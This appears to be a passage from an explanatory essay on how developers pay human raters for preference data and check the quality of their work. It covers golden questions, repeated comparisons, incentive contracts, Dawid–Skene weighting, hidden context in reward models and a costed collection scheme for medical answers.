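Many developers buy comparisons from a vendor instead of hiring raters themselves. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries and puts the cost of a smaller contract at about \$500,000. Developers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Lambert doesn't explain how vendors pay individual raters.

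Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found details about the InstructGPT raters but no further information for GPT-4 and later work. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone uses a prior-free payment, but developers disclose so little that a vendor could be using one without outsiders knowing.

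A developer could write a new rule for paying raters into its contract with the vendor. To check that the vendor had applied the rule, the developer would need an identifier for the rater on every report.

### Choosing questions with known answers

A *golden question* is one whose answer the developer already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that golden questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the other questions. If informed people split evenly on a comparison, a rater's choice doesn't show how much effort she made. If she can recognize the golden questions, she can take care on those alone.

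Their method runs an existing reward model over the unlabelled comparisons. If the reward model gives one output a probability $\hat p$ of winning, its certainty is $2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, and the developer keeps the comparisons with the highest certainty. Human experts can then remove bad comparisons. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the reward model matched the recorded human choice in over 90% of the top tenth of comparisons by certainty.

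The paper recommends a few tens of golden questions, or up to a hundred. The following calculation shows why a handful is too few. It assumes that a careful rater gets 99% of golden questions right and that a careless one tosses a coin:

| Golden questions | Right answers needed | Always guesses: passes | Careful 80% of the time: passes | Always careful: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 80% | 98% |
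| 20 | 18 | 0.02% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 95 | almost never | 3% | 99.9% |

With twenty check questions, a developer catches almost every rater who guesses every answer but misses 63% of those who skip a fifth of the work. Raters can also learn to recognise a small set of questions and so avoid being caught.

The researchers tried their questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. Two of these were golden, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half of the participants saw golden comparisons that included an instruction to select a particular response, while the other half saw golden comparisons that looked like ordinary ones.

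With ordinary-looking questions, people who passed got 92.2% of the other seven comparisons right, and people who failed got 81.1%. With the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions therefore separated better raters from worse ones by 11 points instead of 7, but that four-point improvement amounts to less than a third of one comparison per person. Both groups were offered the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

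The two criteria can also conflict. The comparisons with the most certain answers are often the easiest, and a rater who knows this can answer the obvious comparisons carefully and guess on the rest. The Prolific test couldn't detect this, because its other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers.

Golden questions seldom reveal a rater's rare knowledge, and badly chosen ones penalize raters who have it. Suppose earlier raters missed a drug interaction and chose a polished answer that overlooks it. A reward model trained on their choices may assign a very high probability to that answer being better. If the developer then makes the comparison a golden question, a pharmacist who notices the interaction and chooses the other answer loses her bonus. The expert who reviews the questions can prevent this only if they know about the interaction.

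### Asking the same question twice

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking raters against their own earlier choices. The developer repeats some comparisons later in the batch and counts how often the rater makes the same choice. The check requires no expert, and two careful raters with different tastes can both pass.

Their model assumes that a rater is careful with a share $\eta$ of comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest. When she is careful, she repeats her choice with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ allows for changes of mind. Her two choices then match with probability

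$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta\,(1-\delta)$$

If $\delta$ is 0.02, a rater who is always careful agrees with her own earlier answer 99% of the time, and one who always guesses does so 50% of the time.

Checking against an expert works less well when preferences are divided. Suppose 70% of people, including experts, would choose the first of two outputs. A careful rater then agrees with a randomly chosen expert only 58% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that telling careful raters from less careful ones takes 100 to 500 inspected comparisons on three of four preference datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences are clear. The 100 to 500 range is a best case, because it assumes the inspector knows exactly how divided the population is. On those three datasets, a developer would have to inspect a few hundred of the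 thousand comparisons a rater might complete in a week, and could almost hire the inspectors to do the rating instead.

A self-consistency check doesn't penalise the pharmacist for what she knows. She recognises the drug interaction both times, so she gives the same answer, even if her peers disagree. But the check doesn't reward her knowledge either, and a rater who always picks the longer output passes perfectly without reading either one. The model leaves out such raters by assuming that everyone who isn't careful chooses at random. It also assumes equal care on every comparison, whereas a tired rater is more likely to skip the few that require a search.

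### Turning a check into a contract

Both papers treat payment as a *principal–agent* problem. The developer sets the contract, and the rater then chooses how careful to be. The developer can observe that care only through its checks. A *binary contract* pays a base wage plus a bonus if the rater passes a test. A *linear contract* pays in proportion to the share of checks passed.

Suppose a rater values the effort of judging 100 comparisons carefully at \$50. A linear contract could pay her \$102 times the share of repeated comparisons on which she is consistent. She would earn \$101 on average if she is always careful and \$51 if she always guesses, and the \$50 difference covers her effort. Ignoring the effort of the repeats, the careful rater earns \$1.01 per comparison, against \$3.63 for the same effort under the bonus-penalty payment. But a rater who always picks the longer output also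 earns the full \$102, because her choices are consistent.

If the rater cares only about her average pay, even one repeated comparison is enough in theory. Most people dislike risk, though, so the developer has to pay them extra for the chance that a careful rater fails by bad luck. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares each contract with an ideal in which the developer can observe care directly. With $n$ checks, the developer's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to

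$$\frac{1}{I\,n}\ \text{ for a linear contract} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\ \text{ for a binary one}$$

where $I$ is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how much one check reveals about a rater's care. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to 25% under the linear contract and to about 44% under the binary one. No contract can shrink it at a faster rate than the linear one.

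The bonus does worse because raters respond to it. If a rater's effort were fixed, the developer would soon very rarely misjudge her as checks were added. But a rater who knows the test has become more accurate can take less care, until she is only just above the threshold and can still miss the bonus by chance. The golden-questions paper extends this result to a much wider class of tests. It also gives an argument for bonuses, which is that a threshold lets the developer control the level of care more precisely.

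These results assume that effort becomes steadily more burdensome as quality rises, that pay has upper and lower limits, and that the developer knows the rater's preferences well enough to predict her response. They also assume that a careful rater's choice is a random draw from the population's preferences. This is a more serious problem for private information, because it rules out a rater who knows more than the population, such as a pharmacist.

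### How much data each check needs

Peer prediction can be measured the same way. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to tell a rater who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. The peer's figures come from the earlier three-answer example, in which two honest raters agree 66% of the time.

| What the developer compares the rater with | Always careful: matches | Careful 80% of the time: matches | Comparisons needed |
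|---|---|---|---|
| A known answer | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 60 |
| Her own earlier choice | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 60 |
| An expert, when 95% of people prefer the same output | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| One honest peer | 66.0% | 62.8% | about 2,400 |
| An expert, when 70% of people prefer the same output | 58.0% | 56.4% | about 10,000 |

Peer comparisons are therefore a weak way to decide whom to dismiss. They are better suited to setting incentives, because a rater can respond to her average pay even if the developer is unsure about her. They also take no extra work when several raters already judge each output, while someone has to write and replace golden questions. And developers can use a peer's report to reward a finding that isn't in any answer key, provided the peer is likely to have made it too.

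### Giving accurate raters more weight

Once the developer has the reports, it can still correct for differences between raters. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to the drug answers, it has three steps:

1. Use the majority vote as a first guess about which answers are flawed.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and estimate how often each rater misses flaws and raises false alarms.
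3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is flawed, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose the method finds that Anna notices 90% of flaws and raises false alarms on 2% of sound answers, while Ben and Carla have the usual rates of 70% and 10%. Anna reports a flaw and the other two report none. Her report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 45, and each of theirs divides them by 3, so the probability rises from 20% to 56%. If the developer had treated all three as ordinary raters, the probability would have been 16%.

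The developer can pass such probabilities on to the reward model. If it believes that one output is better with probability $q$, it replaces the usual loss for that pair with

$$-\,q\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the first output's lead in score. With $q=0.9$, the best-fitting lead is 2.2 points.

Dawid and Skene's method makes the same assumptions about raters' errors as surrogate scoring rules, so obscure interactions cause errors in it too. If the pharmacist finds such interactions in 5% of answers and enough other raters judge those answers sound, the method counts her discoveries as false alarms. It then estimates her false-alarm rate at 16% instead of 10% and gives all her flaw reports less weight. The developer can reduce this problem by setting the verdict to the specialist's wherever a specialist has checked an answer.

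### Modelling what a rater could have known

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true values. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

A simple version shows how such an adjustment can work. Suppose a share $k$ of raters can check the relevant fact, and the rest choose at random:

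$$\Pr(\text{the rater picks the first output}) = k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-k)\,\tfrac12$$

If 60% of raters choose the accurate output, ordinary training gives it a reward lead of 0.41. But if only a quarter of the raters could check the outputs and the rest chose at random, then 90% of the informed raters must have chosen the accurate one, and its lead should be 2.2. The correction depends heavily on $k$, the share of raters who could check. If half could, the lead would be only 0.85. The correction also fails if uninformed raters favour the polished answer, unless the developer measures and models that tendency too.

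Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the developer doesn't adjust for *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including facts only the rater knows. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks outputs by *Borda count*, an output's average probability of being preferred to the other outputs. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score.

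An output's rank can depend on what else the developer shows. Suppose 45% of raters notice that a polished answer omits a warning. The polished answer then beats a plain answer that includes the warning by 55% to 45%. If the developer adds a clumsy answer that also includes the warning, the 55% who noticed nothing rank the three as polished, plain, clumsy, and the others rank them as plain, clumsy, polished. The polished answer wins 55% of its comparisons on average, but the plain one wins 72.5%, so the reward model now scores the plain answer higher, even though the raters' knowledge hasn't changed.

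Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to reveal such splits by estimating a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number. On a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the model detected the conflict without data on which raters had which instructions. Penalising outputs with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to favour responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

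A wide spread on the drug answers would be a good reason to consult a specialist. The specialist is still needed because the spread looks the same whether a minority of raters spotted a danger or disliked the tone.

### Comparing whole datasets

A developer may also want to know which of two vendors delivered more reliable reports. *Data Reliability Scoring* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compare the reliability of datasets without the true answers, using a separate observation related to the truth. For answers about drugs, this could be the result of an automatic search of a drug-interaction database. The developer doesn't need to know how accurate the search is.

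Their *Gram determinant score* measures how strongly the reports and the observation vary together. With two possible reports and two possible search results, it depends on the determinant of the table of their joint probabilities, much as Kong's payment does. Suppose the search flags 60% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. Honest raters produce a determinant of 0.0384, and raters who hide half of the flaws they find produce 0.0192. A search that flagged 90% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones would double both determinants without changing the vendors' ranking.

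Both vendors have to judge the same answers, because a different rate of flaws would also change the score. The search results must be related to the truth, and their errors must not depend on the raters' reports. If the database lacks an obscure interaction, a vendor whose pharmacists find it will score slightly lower. The researchers tested the score on artificial noise, images and employment records, but not on preference data.

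### One way to collect the reports

A developer could combine these methods with the payments for private information. The table sets out one such scheme for answers about medicines and what supports each step:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether the answer contains a factual error. Ask separately how much the rater likes its style. | Some evidence that rating aspects separately improves results |
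| 2. Give each answer to three raters, at least two with the same specialism. | Peer payments require overlap; matching specialists is an inference |
| 3. Shuffle the answers separately for each rater. | Proof that it defeats coordination by position, though not by length |
| 4. Ask for a verdict, a forecast of the other raters' verdicts and a one-sentence reason. | Mostly favourable tests of forecasts; tests of scoring written reviews, but without paid raters |
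| 5. Pay a flat fee for judgements of style. Pay for factual reports by specialist checks, or by peers' reports where no specialist can check. | Proofs, and one experiment in which peer bets increased effort on another task |
| 6. Have a specialist check a random 5% of answers, plus any flaw that its finder expects others to miss. | Proof for random checks; the additional checks are an inference |
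| 7. Estimate the probability of an error from the factual reports, and train on it separately from the style ratings. | Established statistics for pooling; the combination is an inference |

The additional checks in step 6 are meant to give the pharmacist a reason to report what she found. A rater who finds an ordinary flaw forecasts that 48% of her peers will report one, but the pharmacist, who finds an obscure interaction, forecasts 10%. The developer could promise to have a specialist check any reported flaw with a forecast below 20% and to base the payment on the specialist's verdict. The specialist could use the pharmacist's one-sentence explanation to find the flaw. A rater who invented an obscure flaw would know that the specialist would check it. Some raters might understate their forecasts to have ordinary findings checked too, so the developer should also pay for accurate forecasts.

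Collecting reports on 1,000 answers could cost \$12.80 per answer, before paying for forecasts and style ratings. If 30 raters each judged 100 answers and five of each rater's answers were checked at random, the payments calculated earlier would average \$3.10 per report, or \$9,300 in total. A specialist who charges \$35 per check would cost \$1,750 for the 50 random checks, and another \$1,750 if raters found obscure flaws in 50 other answers. Paying raters a flat 50 cents per report would cost \$1.50 per answer, but would give them no financial reason to look anything up.

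A small trial could show whether the full scheme is worth its extra cost over a flat fee. The developer could have specialists plant obscure errors in some answers, randomly assign raters to the flat fee or the full scheme, and compare how many planted errors each group reports. It should also count false alarms, since a scheme that rewards unusual findings may produce more false alarms as well as more correct reports.
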